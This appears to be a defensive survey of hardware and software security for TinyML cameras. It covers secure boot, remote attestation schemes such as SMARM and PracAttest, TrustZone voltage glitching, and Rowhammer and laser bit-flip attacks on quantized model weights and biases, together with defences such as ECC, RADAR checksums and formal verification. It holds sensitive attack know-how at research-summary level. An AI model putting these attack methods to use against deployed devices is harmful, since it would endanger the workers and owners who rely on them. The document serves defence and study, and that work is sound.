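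Baciu, Braeken and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Tiny Machine Learning on Edge Devices*, built a chain of this kind on a fairly large microcontroller with 2 MB of flash and 640 KB of working memory. Startup took 51 to 53 milliseconds for application images of 416 to 1,426 KB, so the size of the model hardly affected it. Memory use was the bigger drawback, because the chip vendor's software for the Secure World took up 360 KB of flash and 140 KB of working memory. On the board described earlier, which has 256 KB of working memory, it would take up more than half.

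The device also kept two firmware slots so that it could receive a new version in one while running the old version from the other. At the next restart, the boot code checked the new version and copied it over the old one only if the check succeeded. This arrangement left about 641 KB for a model, enough for the 325 KB person detector.

### Rollback to an old version

Firmware's signature remains valid after the supplier releases a newer version. Suppose version 3 of the camera's firmware fixes a flaw in version 2 that lets malware in over the network. An attacker can reinstall version 2 with its genuine signature, and secure boot will accept it.

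A version counter stops such a rollback. The device keeps a number *c*, which can only increase, in fuses or other protected storage. The boot code starts an image with version number *v* only if the signature is valid and *v* ≥ *c*. Once the new version has been shown to work, the boot code raises *c* to *v*. If it raised *c* earlier and version 3 crashed at start-up, the device would reject version 2 and have nothing left to run. Until *c* rises, however, an attacker can still roll the device back to version 2.

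If the supplier updates the model separately, the model needs its own counter, or an attacker could combine current firmware with an old model. The supplier also has to decide which old models to block. A model that misses more people than its successor has no security flaw in the usual sense, but an attacker trying to keep the machine running would want to reinstall it.

Secure boot has two limits that a counter does not remove. It checks the software only at start-up, and a factory camera may run for months without a restart. The check also happens inside the camera, so the controller does not receive the result.

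### Remote attestation step by step

In remote attestation, the camera is the prover, and the controller, or a server that checks on its behalf, is the verifier. Laohajirapan and Rattanavipanon (2026), in *SMARM+*, divide the protocol into three steps. The verifier sends a challenge *N*, which is a nonce or a rising counter. Code in the camera's root of trust then measures the program memory *M* and returns

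*R* = MAC(*k*, *N* ‖ *M*),

where *k* is the key that both sides share. Finally, the verifier computes the same value from its reference copy of the memory. If the two agree, the camera's memory matched the reference when the code measured it. If they differ, or no answer arrives, the verifier treats the camera as compromised.

The measuring code needs as much protection as the key. If it ran in the Normal World, malware could point it at a saved copy of the original software. For a larger deployment, a plant may prefer signatures. The camera then signs SHA-256(*M*) together with *N*, and the verifier needs only the expected hash, not a copy of the memory.

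Code and weights should stay the same, but the picture and the intermediate results change constantly, so the verifier cannot know their correct hash. Leaving them out of *M* would let malware hide there. Carpent, Eldefrawy and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling Remote Attestation and Safety-Critical Operation on Simple IoT Devices*, suggest sending the verifier a copy of the changing data if it is small, or erasing it before the measurement if nobody needs it. Erasing would suit the camera, which can take another picture.

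### How a model's hash enters an attestation token

A plant with hundreds of cameras has to keep track of many combinations of hardware, firmware and model. An Entity Attestation Token (EAT) presents the evidence in a standard format, as a signed list of claims. Each claim has a label and a value, and might give the chip's identity, a software version or the verifier's challenge. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, defines the format and many of the labels. In 2025 there were no standard labels for machine-learning models, so Baciu and colleagues proposed a set.

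Their device produces two tokens. The vendor's software in the Secure World creates a platform token, which identifies the chip and lists the hash and version of each program on it. The software signs this token with a key unique to the chip. Developers are not supposed to modify this software, which is one reason the claims about the model are in a separate token. The model token contains the model's name, version, publisher and hash, and is signed with a key belonging to the device manufacturer or another company. It also contains the verifier's challenge and the SHA-256 hash of the platform token, which links the two tokens so that nobody can combine the platform token of an intact camera with the model token of another.

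The device measures the model by computing H(*w* ‖ *N*), where *w* is the whole TensorFlow Lite file, including weights, layer settings and metadata, and *N* is a nonce. It writes the hash into a space left for it in a token that the developers prepared when they trained the model, and then adds the signature. The nonce changes the hash every time, so the verifier needs a copy of the model to compute the expected value. The token's other claims, such as the model's accuracy and training data, come from the publisher. The device cannot measure them, and the signature only shows that nobody has changed them since signing.

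In the basic version, the platform token has 547 bytes and the model token 537, and the device produced both in 27.8 milliseconds. For a small model that detects unusual machine sounds, adding a description of the model's architecture increased the model token to 4,218 bytes with numbers as labels and 9,468 bytes with words. With the description, attestation could take up to six times as long as an inference, which Baciu and colleagues assumed takes 15 to 20 milliseconds. For the person detector, the description would take about 55 KB. The plant could omit it, because the hash of the model file already determines the architecture.

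The figure of 27.8 milliseconds excludes the time to hash the model, because the device used a hash that the manufacturer had stored beforehand. Baciu and colleagues consider this acceptable if the weights never change in operation, but an attacker may change weights that the owner leaves alone. Such a token shows which model the manufacturer installed, and it would look the same after malware had overwritten that model. To detect such a change, the camera has to hash its model afresh, which adds to the 27.8 milliseconds.

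Even a freshly computed hash can be wrong if malware supplies the data being hashed. In the prototype, the model passes to the Secure World in 12 KB pieces through a buffer that both worlds share. If the application in the Normal World fills this buffer, as the description suggests, malware there could supply the original model while running a different one. Code in the Secure World can prevent this by reading the model directly from flash, provided the interpreter uses that same copy.

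### The gap between checking and use

Attestation describes the memory only at the moment of measurement. Malware that arrives afterwards can run undetected until the next check, and if it removes itself before then, the next report will show nothing wrong. Carpent and colleagues call this transient malware. It may even get advance warning of a check, because the verifier's request usually arrives through the device's ordinary communication software, which the malware controls.

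In *ERASMUS*, by Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik, the device measures itself regularly and stores the results until the verifier collects them. If the measurements are a time *T* apart, malware that does not know the schedule and stays for a shorter time *d* has a *d*/*T* chance of being caught. Malware that stays for two minutes has a 3% chance of being caught with hourly measurements and a 40% chance with measurements every five minutes. Malware that knows the schedule can avoid every measurement, so the device should vary the times and keep them secret from its ordinary software.

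Frequent measurements take time away from the device's main task. Carpent and colleagues give the example of a fire alarm that reads its temperature sensor once a second. On the single-board computer they tested, measuring 1 GB of memory would take about seven seconds. If a fire breaks out just after a measurement begins, and the measurement can't be interrupted, the alarm stays silent until the measurement ends.

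Allowing interruptions would solve that problem but let malware evade the measurement. Suppose the code measures memory from beginning to end and malware sits in the second half. Once the code has measured the first half, the malware interrupts it, copies itself into the first half and restores the original content of its old location. The code then measures the right content in every block and produces a valid report, although the malware is still in memory.

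The device can prevent such moves by making memory read-only during the measurement. Locking all memory for the whole measurement would stop other programs from saving their data, so Carpent and colleagues also describe less restrictive versions. In one, the device locks all memory at the start and releases each block after measuring it, so the result accurately reflects what memory contained when the measurement began. This would suit the camera's code and weights, which change only during updates. The chip needs a memory lock that malware cannot undo.

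### PracAttest: one random segment at a time

Another way to shorten the interruptions is to measure only a small piece of memory each time. Abidi, Kumar and Sen (2021) tried this in *Practical Attestation for Edge Devices Running Compute Heavy Machine Learning Applications*, using a Raspberry Pi 3, which is far more powerful than a microcontroller. Hashing its whole Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, took about two seconds, and the application paused during that time.

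Their system, PracAttest, divides the 8.5 MB kernel into 2,130 segments of 4 KB and stores a reference hash for each in the Secure World. The hashes take up 66 KB. For each check, the Secure World halts the application, picks one segment at random, compares its hash with the reference and lets the application continue. It then waits for a random time between zero and *u* × *T*ₘ, where *u* is the share of the processor in use and *T*ₘ is about a tenth of the application's normal inference time. Checks are therefore more frequent when the processor is less busy.

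Abidi and colleagues wrote three applications to test PracAttest. PolIoT measures air pollution from a vehicle and counts the traffic around it. TrafIoT estimates traffic density from camera images and controls a traffic signal. FaceIoT takes a picture when a motion sensor detects someone entering a building, and identifies the face. They compared PracAttest with Shadow-Box, an earlier system that is also designed to avoid busy periods but checks processor use only once a second. For PracAttest, the attestation time in the table is the expected time to detect malware that occupies 0.5% of the segments.

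| Application | Mean attestation time, Shadow-Box | Mean attestation time, PracAttest | Inference time without attestation | Inference time with PracAttest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolIoT | 701 s | 14.3 s | 0.90 s | 0.95 s |
| TrafIoT | 947 s | 12.2 s | 0.53 s | 0.54 s |
| FaceIoT | 18.9 s | 15.4 s | 1.36 s | 1.40 s |

Abidi and colleagues summarise this as 50 to 80 times faster attestation. That figure holds for PolIoT and TrafIoT, which keep the processor busy, but the gain is only about a fifth for FaceIoT, which is idle most of the time. The figure is also relative to Shadow-Box. Hashing the whole kernel at once takes two seconds, which is several times faster than PracAttest. PracAttest barely slows the application, but it discovers malware later.

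The system is not designed to defend against attackers with physical access. Nor does it cover return-oriented programming, in which an attacker leaves the code intact but makes the processor run existing fragments of it in a harmful order, or similar attacks that manipulate only data. The system hashes only the kernel. A kernel module then checks the application's files, so a replaced model would be detected only if the model file were on that module's list.

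### How many random checks are enough

Suppose malware occupies one of *n* segments and stays there. A random check misses it with probability 1 − 1/*n*, so *k* independent checks find it with probability

1 − (1 − 1/*n*)ᵏ.

For *n* = 100 and *k* = 300, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Reaching 95% takes roughly three times as many checks as there are segments. PracAttest's 2,130 segments would therefore need about 6,400 checks, which would take nearly a minute at the pace of the PolIoT test. This is longer than the table suggests because a check is less likely to hit malware in a single segment than malware in ten or eleven.

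The calculation assumes that the malware's position is independent of which segment is checked next. Malware that stays in one place cannot violate this assumption, but malware that moves can if it learns anything about the checks. If it can predict the next segment or interrupt a check that has begun, it can avoid each check, and even a thousand checks may find nothing. Moving without such information does not help, because an unpredictable check still has a 1/*n* chance of hitting the segment the malware occupies. Abidi and colleagues rely on this when they calculate the detection rate for moving malware.

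Because malware can move, the device also can't rely on checking each of the 100 segments once, without repeats. Those 100 checks would be certain to find malware that stayed in place, but malware that moved could enter a segment the device had already checked and avoid detection for the rest of the round.

### SMARM: measuring memory in a secret order

SMARM, a method from 2018, measures the whole memory in one pass but makes this evasion unreliable. The device measures the blocks in a random order, which it changes for every pass and keeps in protected memory. Other programs may interrupt between blocks but not within one. Malware can therefore tell how many blocks the device has measured but not which ones.

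Suppose the malware fits into one block. If it stays put, the device will find it. If it moves once, halfway through the pass, it has a one in two chance of surviving until then and a one in two chance of landing in a block that the device has already measured, so it escapes with a probability of 25%. Its best strategy, according to Carpent and colleagues, is to move to a random place after every block. It then evades each of the *n* measurements with probability 1 − 1/*n*, and the whole pass with probability

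(1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ ≈ 1/e ≈ 37%.

This probability is too high after a single pass, but after seven it is below one in a thousand. Carpent and colleagues state that 13 passes bring it below one in a million, but e⁻¹³ is about 2.3 in a million, so it takes 14.

The original SMARM ran on seL4, a small operating system kernel with a mathematical proof of correctness, and its designers did not test it alongside time-critical tasks. Laohajirapan and Rattanavipanon moved it to TrustZone-M and tested it with two common real-time operating systems, FreeRTOS and Zephyr. They used the NUCLEO-L552ZE-Q, the same board Kiri and colleagues used for their inference tests. The Secure World switches off all interrupts while it hashes a block, so the block size determines how long everything else has to wait.

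With blocks of up to 1,024 bytes, a test task ran at almost its normal rate. With 2,048 bytes, the rate fell to 55–75% of normal, and with 4,096 bytes to about 30%. Even a task that had to run only ten times a second slowed down this much, although a block of 4,096 bytes takes less than four milliseconds. A likely explanation is that the operating system keeps time by counting interrupts, often one per millisecond. If it misses two or three during every block, its clock runs slow and delays every task that depends on it.

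Smaller blocks avoid this but make the secret order longer. Storing the order of *n* blocks takes *n* × ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ bits, where the brackets mean rounding up. SMARM+ offers two ways to save that memory. SMARM+PRNG stores only one bit per block, to mark whether the device has measured it, and picks the next block at random from those that remain. SMARM+FPE stores no order. It encrypts the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on with a cipher that turns each block number into a unique block number, so every block comes up exactly once, in an order only the key holder can predict.

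| Method | Block size | Secure memory for the order | Time per pass | Energy per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMARM | 1,024 bytes | 576 bytes | 490 ms | 145 mJ |
| SMARM+PRNG | 1,024 bytes | 64 bytes | 526 ms | 153 mJ |
| SMARM+FPE | 1,024 bytes | 16 bytes | 726 ms | 221 mJ |
| SMARM | 64 bytes | 13,312 bytes | 644 ms | 190 mJ |
| SMARM+PRNG | 64 bytes | 1,024 bytes | 9,310 ms | 2,650 mJ |
| SMARM+FPE | 64 bytes | 16 bytes | 4,229 ms | 1,243 mJ |

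Laohajirapan and Rattanavipanon recommend SMARM+PRNG with blocks of 512 to 1,024 bytes when the Secure World must share its memory with other services. For the plant's camera, the saving seems small. Even if the Secure World has only 64 KB of working memory, 576 bytes are less than 1% of it, so plain SMARM would be enough. The new variants become worth considering when some task on the chip cannot wait a millisecond and the blocks have to be much smaller.

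Seven passes of plain SMARM would take about 3.4 seconds of the camera's processor time, roughly as much as three inferences on the same board. The camera could spread this over a longer period because the measurement runs at the lowest priority. Neither SMARM nor SMARM+ catches malware that deletes itself when the challenge arrives and returns afterwards. Laohajirapan and Rattanavipanon also exclude physical attacks, side channels and attacks that only stop the device from answering.

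### When the root of trust fails

Every method in this section relies on an intact root of trust. Trusted Firmware's *Introduction to Physical protection for MCU developers* lists voltage glitching, which disturbs the power to make a processor skip an instruction, among the attacks TrustZone cannot address.

Saß, Mitev and Sadeghi (2023), in *Oops..! I Glitched It Again!*, used this to disable TrustZone-M on chips from four product lines by three manufacturers. One of those lines was the STM32L5, which includes the chip on the NUCLEO-L552ZE-Q. The attacker needs physical access and some knowledge of the firmware, and must attach wires and perhaps remove a few components. The knowledge is often easy to obtain, because manufacturers publish example code for setting up TrustZone-M and encourage developers to use it.

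The attack works because software has to switch on the separation between the two worlds each time the chip starts. On NXP's chips, the attacker has to skip the instruction that activates the division of memory and the one that activates a second checker on the connection between processor and memory. NXP had anticipated glitching and added a duplicate of the second checker's control register. The start-up code writes to both registers, and the hardware raises an alarm if they differ, so the attacker has to suppress the duplicate write as well. A last glitch keeps the processor in the Secure World when it starts the ordinary application.

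Earlier tools could place only one voltage glitch per trigger signal, so Saß and colleagues built one that could place several. Finding the right timing for all four glitches took between 3.5 and 14 hours. After that, the first glitch succeeded in 45% of attempts, the first two in 2.5%, and the first three in 0.23%. All four succeeded in about three attempts per million, but a million attempts took only a day and a half, so the attack succeeded about once every half day.

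After a successful attack, ordinary software can read and change everything in the Secure World. If the attestation key is there, the attacker can copy it and sign reports with any hash the verifier expects, while the camera runs whatever the attacker chooses. The next normal restart restores the separation, but the stolen key stays valid until the verifier stops accepting it. An attacker who has one camera for half a day can impersonate every camera that shares its key, so giving each camera a separate key limits the damage to one device.

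Saß and colleagues reported the attack to NXP, which acknowledged the findings and began working with them on a patch. They also proposed a defence that works on existing chips, in which software adds a short random delay before each critical instruction so that an attacker no longer knows when it will run. With delays of zero to nine clock cycles before two such instructions, they calculate that hitting both becomes 100 times less likely. If the half-day attack slowed by the same factor, it would take 50 days. That would deter someone with brief access to the camera more than its owner, who has it for years.

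### What happens after a valid report

If the camera passes attestation at 9:00 and sends "no person" at 9:01, the report shows that the approved code and model were in memory at 9:00, but not whether the code ran at 9:01, which picture it processed or whether it finished. A return-oriented attack could have skipped the model without changing any measured byte, or a fault could have changed the weights after the check. Malware in unmeasured memory could also have sent the message.

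The controller would need a proof of execution, which ties the camera's answer to one particular run of the code. Signing the message with a key from the Secure World is not enough if the ordinary software can request a signature for any text. Attesting the camera immediately before and after each picture would not be enough either, because malware could replace the result in between and restore the memory before the second measurement.

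## Bit flips in weights and code

A model can change in memory after the camera has verified its signature and hash, even if no program writes to it. Memory stores each bit as a small charge or voltage, and an accident or an attack can disturb it enough to flip the bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

### How stored bits change

Radiation causes some flips. STMicroelectronics, which makes the STM32 microcontrollers, warns that a stray alpha particle can flip a bit in SRAM, the chips' working memory. Researchers have also tested larger edge chips in particle beams while they ran neural networks. According to *Evaluation of Xilinx Deep Learning Processing Unit under Neutron Irradiation* (2022), only a small portion of the flips led to a wrong classification. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (Memon, Graczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes a test aimed at space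 missions, in which the workload stopped seven times and the chip also produced wrong outputs without warning. In the plant, the controller can respond to a stopped camera as if it had reported "person", but it can't recognise a wrong output that comes without warning.

Low supply voltage also makes memory unreliable, which some designers accept to save energy. *Implementing Binary Transformers with Approximate Memories* (2026) cites measurements on one SRAM in which tolerating one wrong bit in a hundred cut switching power by 71.6%. In the benchmark's 325 KB person detector, that rate would corrupt about 27,000 bits. An ordinary microcontroller runs at a voltage where such errors are rare, unless its power supply fails or somebody tampers with it.

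An attacker with physical access can cause faults in the chip with a laser or an electromagnetic pulse. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar et al., 2026) lists 17 earlier experiments with physical faults in embedded neural networks, 12 of them on microcontrollers. In some of these experiments, the fault made the processor skip an instruction and, for example, leave a layer's calculation early. Such a fault doesn't change the stored program or weights, so checking them afterwards doesn't detect it.

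Rowhammer is an attack that flips bits in DRAM, which is usually the main memory on larger boards. DRAM stores bits as charge in tightly packed rows. If a program reads the same rows very often, neighbouring rows lose charge and some of their bits flip. The attacker needs neither physical access nor permission to write to the affected memory. Microcontrollers use on-chip SRAM and flash instead of DRAM, so Rowhammer does not threaten the plant's camera. It could threaten a version of the camera built on a Linux board that also runs other software.

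How long a flip lasts depends on where it occurs. Larger boards copy the weights into working memory, and a restart removes any flip there by replacing the copy. The benchmark model's weights stay in the microcontroller's flash, where a flip persists after a restart.

### What one flip does to a neuron

Models for microcontrollers commonly store each weight as an 8-bit whole number from −128 to 127. The lower seven bits represent 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the top bit represents −128, so 85 is stored as 01010101, or 64 + 16 + 4 + 1. If the top bit flips, the number becomes 11010101, or −128 + 85 = −43. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this flip to introduce the problem.

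A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and then adds a constant called the bias. Suppose a neuron has the weights 85, −20 and 12, the inputs 100, 60 and 50, and a bias of zero. Its sum is

85 × 100 − 20 × 60 + 12 × 50 = 7,900.

After the flip it is

−43 × 100 − 20 × 60 + 12 × 50 = −4,900.

Many networks replace negative sums with zero, so a neuron that responded strongly before the flip now outputs zero. If the lowest bit had flipped instead, 85 would have become 84 and the sum would have changed by about 1%, to 7,800. A convolutional layer, the usual type in image models, applies the same weight at every position, so a single flip can affect results across the whole image.

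Weights stored as floating-point numbers are more fragile because some of their bits set the exponent. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, one flip turns 0.078125 into 1.25 × 2¹²⁴, a number with 38 digits. In *The Weight of a Bit*, Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026) confirmed the difference by applying electromagnetic pulses to a memory chip that held the weights of four image classifiers. After a single pulse, the floating-point versions lost almost all their accuracy, while the 8-bit version of one classifier, VGG-11, still chose the right label about 70% of the time.

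### Random flips and chosen flips

A quantized model stores its weights as small whole numbers, and flipping most of their bits has little effect. In 2019, Rakin, He and Fan showed that an attacker who picks the right bits needs to flip very few to damage the model's accuracy. Their method uses a copy of the model and some sample pictures to estimate how much each flip would increase the model's errors, flips the most harmful bit, and then repeats the calculation.

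*RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021) reports that thirteen chosen bit flips cut the accuracy of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier with about 94 million bits of weights, from around 70% to below 0.2%. A hundred random flips lowered it by less than one percentage point. When Li and colleagues repeated the attack with ten flips at a time, 913 of 1,000 chosen bits were the top bit of a weight, and most of the weights had been close to zero. Flipping the top bit changes a weight of 3, for example, to −125.

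An owner would notice a classifier that is almost always wrong. Later attacks change the answer only for selected inputs, so testing the camera with a few ordinary pictures would not reveal them.

The 2019 method assumed flips in DRAM. Dumont, Hector and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Parameter-based Attacks against Embedded Neural Networks with Laser Injection*, adapted it to a microcontroller with weights in flash. They milled away the chip's packaging and used a laser to change individual bits from 0 to 1. The model had 620 parameters and recognised handwritten digits with 92% accuracy. Five altered bits reduced this to 39%, and ten reduced it to 25%.

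The laser changed the value only while the processor was reading it. The stored bit stayed intact, so a hash computed afterwards would still be correct. This makes the attack hard to detect, but the attacker has to repeat it during every inference. It also requires an opened chip, laboratory equipment and, in this test, full knowledge of the model.

### Attacks without knowledge of the parameters

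Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) show in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* that a supplier cannot prevent chosen bit flips just by keeping the weights secret. Their attacker knows the model's architecture (its layers and their sizes) but has neither the weights nor any training or test data. The attacker runs an ordinary program on the same machine as the model and causes flips by Rowhammer, which requires the program and the model to share DRAM.

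The attack exploits the biases in an "8-bit" model, which inference software keeps at 32 bits because each bias is added to a sum that would not fit into eight. Flipping one bit of an 8-bit weight changes that sum by at most 128 times the input, or 32,640 for the largest 8-bit input of 255. Flipping bit *k* of a bias, counting from zero, changes the sum by 2ᵏ. From *k* = 15 upwards, this is more than the change from any weight flip, so 17 of the 32 bits in each bias are especially dangerous. The attacker doesn't need to know which of them will flip, or what the bias was before.

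In ResNet-18, one random flip among the 32-bit numbers reduced accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, while one among the 8-bit weights did not reduce it. Abumandour and colleagues then simulated the attack on six small and medium-sized networks, assuming that every attempted flip succeeds. In at least 89.8% of runs, accuracy fell to the level of random guessing within 32 flips. They also carried out the attack in 24 to 32 seconds on a real server with DDR4 memory, a recent type of DRAM with built-in protection against Rowhammer. One target was a person detector with 85.4% accuracy, about the same as the benchmark model. The attack reduced its median accuracy to 50.2%, no better than random guessing.

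Two detectors with 50% accuracy can fail in very different ways. If half the test pictures contain people, a detector scores 50% whether it always reports "person", which would stop the plant's machine, or always reports "no person", which would endanger workers. An attacker who doesn't know the weights has little control over which failure occurs, so the attack is better suited to sabotage than to hiding a particular person.

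Abumandour and colleagues exclude on-chip SRAM from their Rowhammer attack, so the attack does not apply to the microcontroller camera. The camera's biases still have the same weakness, because TensorFlow Lite also stores them as 32-bit numbers. A laser or particle that hit a bias could do similar damage. A random hit is unlikely to land on a bias, since 8-bit weights make up between 90.3% and 99.8% of the parameter bits in the six networks.

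### Flips in the code that runs the model

Developers can also compile a model into a standalone program. The layer structure then becomes part of the machine code, and a bit flip there can change which calculations the processor performs or which data it uses.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits*, studied 16 such programs and found an average of 16,599 vulnerable bits per program. In their Rowhammer tests on DDR4 memory, an average of 1.4 flips reduced a model to guessing. Quantized models were no safer, although earlier attacks on weights had needed up to 23 times as many flips against them as against floating-point versions. The attacker again needed to know only the architecture. Programs compiled from the same architecture share many vulnerable bits even if their weights differ, so keeping the weights secret provides little protection here either.

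FrameFlip, an attack from 2024, flips bits in a mathematical library that the inference software shares with other programs. According to Abumandour and colleagues, it doesn't require knowledge of the architecture. It can disturb the other programs that use the library, and their failures may reveal the attack.

Both attacks use Rowhammer, so they threaten only boards with DRAM. Checking the code as well as the weights is also useful on a microcontroller, where radiation or a laser could still alter code in flash. A check that covers only the weights would miss changes to the interpreter, the preprocessing and the rule that turns scores into "person" or "no person".

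### How long an altered weight stays in use

The defences differ in what they catch and in how many wrong answers the camera could send before they catch it.

| Defence | What it catches | Longest time an altered weight can stay in use |
|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | One or two flipped bits per memory word | None, because the check happens at every read; no limit if more bits flip and the check misses them |
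| Checksums over groups of weights | Most harmful flips in the top bits of weights | None if the check happens at every load; no limit for flips it misses |
| Periodic rehashing | Any lasting change in the memory it covers | The interval between checks plus the duration of one check |
| Running the model twice from one copy | Faults that affect only one run | No limit for a lasting change |
| Running the model twice from separate copies | Also lasting changes to one copy | Until the change first makes the results differ |
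| Formal verification before deployment | Nothing during operation | No limit, but the change is harmless for the inputs the proof covers |

### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting memory stores check bits with every word of data. When the processor reads the word, the hardware recalculates the check bits and compares them with the stored ones. If one bit has flipped, the differences identify its position, so the hardware can correct it. If two bits have flipped, the hardware can detect the error but not locate it.

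STMicroelectronics' *STM32L4x6 Reference Manual* describes chips with 8 check bits for every 64 bits of flash, an overhead of 12.5%. A double error triggers an interrupt that software cannot switch off, and the camera could respond by reporting "person". On STM32C5 microcontrollers, only one block of SRAM has error correction (ECC), according to Montanari's *How to use RAM ECC on STM32C5*. The designer has to place critical data there and confirm separately that the flash is protected.

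Error-correcting memory works well against accidental bit flips. The benchmark model fills about 41,600 words of 64 bits, so two independent random flips have about a 1 in 41,600 chance of landing in the same word. An attacker who can choose which bits to flip may manage three in one word, which can look like a single error and cause the hardware to make the wrong correction. Malware that changes a weight through a normal memory write also goes undetected, because the hardware calculates new check bits for the new value.

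*SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) avoids the extra storage by hiding the check bits in the least important bits of robust layers. A secret key determines which weights share a set of check bits, so an attacker can't easily concentrate flips in one set. After 500 chosen flips, ResNet-18's accuracy on a ten-category test was 10.1% without correction and 94.9% with it. The test assumed that flips hit only the protected layers, not those holding the check bits. In the hardware version, a circuit checks the weights as they load and adds 0.41% to the accelerator's area. The circuit has to be built into the chip, so existing microcontrollers can't use it.

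### Checksums over groups of weights

RADAR, the scheme by Li and colleagues, works in software. It divides the weights into groups, adds up each group to get a sum *M*, and keeps two bits of the result:

⌊*M*/128⌋ mod 2 and ⌊*M*/256⌋ mod 2,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and mod 2 gives 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd ones. Flipping a weight's top bit changes *M* by exactly 128, which always changes the first of the two bits. The device compares both bits with stored values whenever it loads the weights for a calculation.

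Two flips in opposite directions could cancel out, since one adds 128 and the other subtracts it. RADAR therefore reverses the sign of some weights according to a secret key and groups weights that lie far apart. In tests on ResNet-18, it detected about 9.6 of 10 chosen flips.

With groups of 512 weights, the stored bits took up 5.6 KB and the checks added 1.83% to inference time in a simulation. A cyclic redundancy check (CRC), a common checksum for detecting data errors, needed 36.4 KB and added almost 10%. Smaller models need smaller groups. The plant's person detector would need about 10 KB with groups of eight, the size Li and colleagues used for the small ResNet-20.

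If the bits don't match, RADAR sets the whole group to zero and continues. After ten flips, this raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 0.18% to about 61%, compared with nearly 70% before the attack. A partly erased model may miss people, so the plant would be safer if the camera reported "person" until it had loaded a clean copy of the model.

RADAR protects lower bits less well, though an attacker who avoids the top bit needs about three times as many flips. It does not cover biases or code, which the newer attacks change. If a microcontroller reads a weight from flash once for the checksum and again for the calculation, RADAR would also miss a laser fault during the second read.

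### Periodic rehashing

A hash over all the code and parameters also detects bit flips in biases and compiled code. At the speed that Laohajirapan and Rattanavipanon measured for SMARM on the NUCLEO board, hashing 325 KB takes about 0.3 seconds. Doing so once a minute would use about 0.5% of the processor's time.

The worst case is a flip in the first bytes just after the device has hashed them. The next check starts a minute later and finishes after another 0.3 seconds. At one picture a second, the camera could send about 60 answers from the altered model. Checking every ten seconds would reduce this to about ten answers and use 3% of processor time.

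Many microcontrollers can calculate a CRC in hardware, and STMicroelectronics' *How to use CRC to check the integrity of the internal flash* (2024) explains how to use one to check stored data. A CRC is good at detecting accidental errors, but it has no secret key, and an attacker with enough control over which bits flip could keep its value unchanged. A cryptographic hash does not allow this.

The device must hash the copy of the weights that the model uses. On a larger board, Rowhammer can change the weights in DRAM while the file in storage remains correct. Rehashing cannot detect a laser fault that exists only while the processor reads a weight.

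### Running the model twice

Redundant execution can catch such brief faults. The camera runs the model twice on the same picture and compares the scores. If they differ, it reports "person" or tries again. This doubles the computing time, so the inference that took Kiri and colleagues 1,162 milliseconds on the NUCLEO board would take about 2.3 seconds. Someone walking at a normal pace covers about three metres in that time.

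If both runs use the same altered weight, they produce the same wrong answer. Storing a second copy of the model in flash takes another 325 KB and solves this, provided the same fault doesn't hit both copies. The laser in Dumont and colleagues' experiment produced the same fault repeatedly, so an attacker with such equipment could also repeat it in both runs of a single copy.

Repeating only the most sensitive calculations adds less overhead than repeating all of them. Breier and colleagues cite simulations by Guillemé and colleagues in which hardware repeated selected calculations and chose each result by vote. This improved fault tolerance by about 96% compared with an unprotected model.

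### Proving that a flip cannot change the answer

Formal verification aims to prove in advance that a bit flip would do no harm. BFAVerifier, by Zhang and colleagues, examines one parameter at a time. It replaces the parameter with ranges that include every value it could have after a flip, then calculates how much the network's outputs could change for a given set of inputs. If the correct label always keeps the highest score, the parameter is safe for those inputs.

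The ranges are slightly too wide, so this step sometimes fails to prove that a safe parameter is safe. The tool then turns the question into an exact optimisation problem, which either completes the proof or finds a flip that changes the answer. With 8-bit weights, the first step alone proved 95% to 99% of the tested parameters safe in networks that recognise handwritten digits. It took about 15 hours of GPU time, compared with 488 hours for checking every possible flip separately.

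The results were much worse for networks that give collision-avoidance advice to unmanned aircraft. In 133 of 165 tasks, the tool found a change of at most four bits in a single parameter that violated the required behaviour. It proved 14 tasks safe and ran out of time on the other 18. Even so, at least 98% of the parameters were safe on average for each property tested. A designer could use such results to decide which parameters most need a checksum or a second copy.

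Applying this to the plant's camera would be difficult. The tested networks were small and not convolutional, and Zhang and colleagues expect the ranges to be considerably less precise for convolutional ones. Each proof covers only a limited set of inputs, such as one picture and its slight variations, and allows for only one altered parameter. The person detector that Abumandour and colleagues attacked has 211,000 parameters, so there are about 22 billion pairs that could be altered.

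A proof that covers changes to single parameters would still be useful against radiation if the camera also rehashed its memory. The first random flip would be harmless for the pictures the proof covers, and the next hash check would probably detect it before a second flip occurred. An attacker who can flip several bits within the same minute could defeat this combination.

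## Proof that one inference was executed

Attestation does not show whether the approved code and model produced a particular answer. To establish this, the controller needs evidence that the intended program started after the controller's request, ran to the end and produced that answer.

### Request, run, signature, check

In a proof-of-execution protocol, the controller sends a request that names a function *F* and contains a nonce *N* and any settings *I* that *F* needs. For the camera, *F* would contain the driver that fetches the picture, the preprocessing, the interpreter and the rule that turns scores into "person" or "no person". The camera's root of trust starts *F*, keeps all other software from interfering until *F* has finished, and takes its output *O*. Only then does it compute

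σ = Sign(*sk*, *F* ‖ *N* ‖ *I* ‖ *O*),

where *sk* is the camera's private key and *F* stands for the function's machine code. The camera returns *O* and σ. The controller uses the camera's public key to check σ against the code it expects, the nonce and settings it sent and the output it received. If any of these differ from what the camera signed, the check fails and the controller discards the answer.

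*APEX* (De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first design of this kind for very small devices. Under its definition, an accepted proof must mean that *F* ran completely and without interruption between the verifier's request and the device's response, and that *O* came from that run. The definition assumes an attacker who controls all the ordinary software on the device. The attacker wins if the verifier accepts a proof when no such run took place, or when the output is not the one the run produced.

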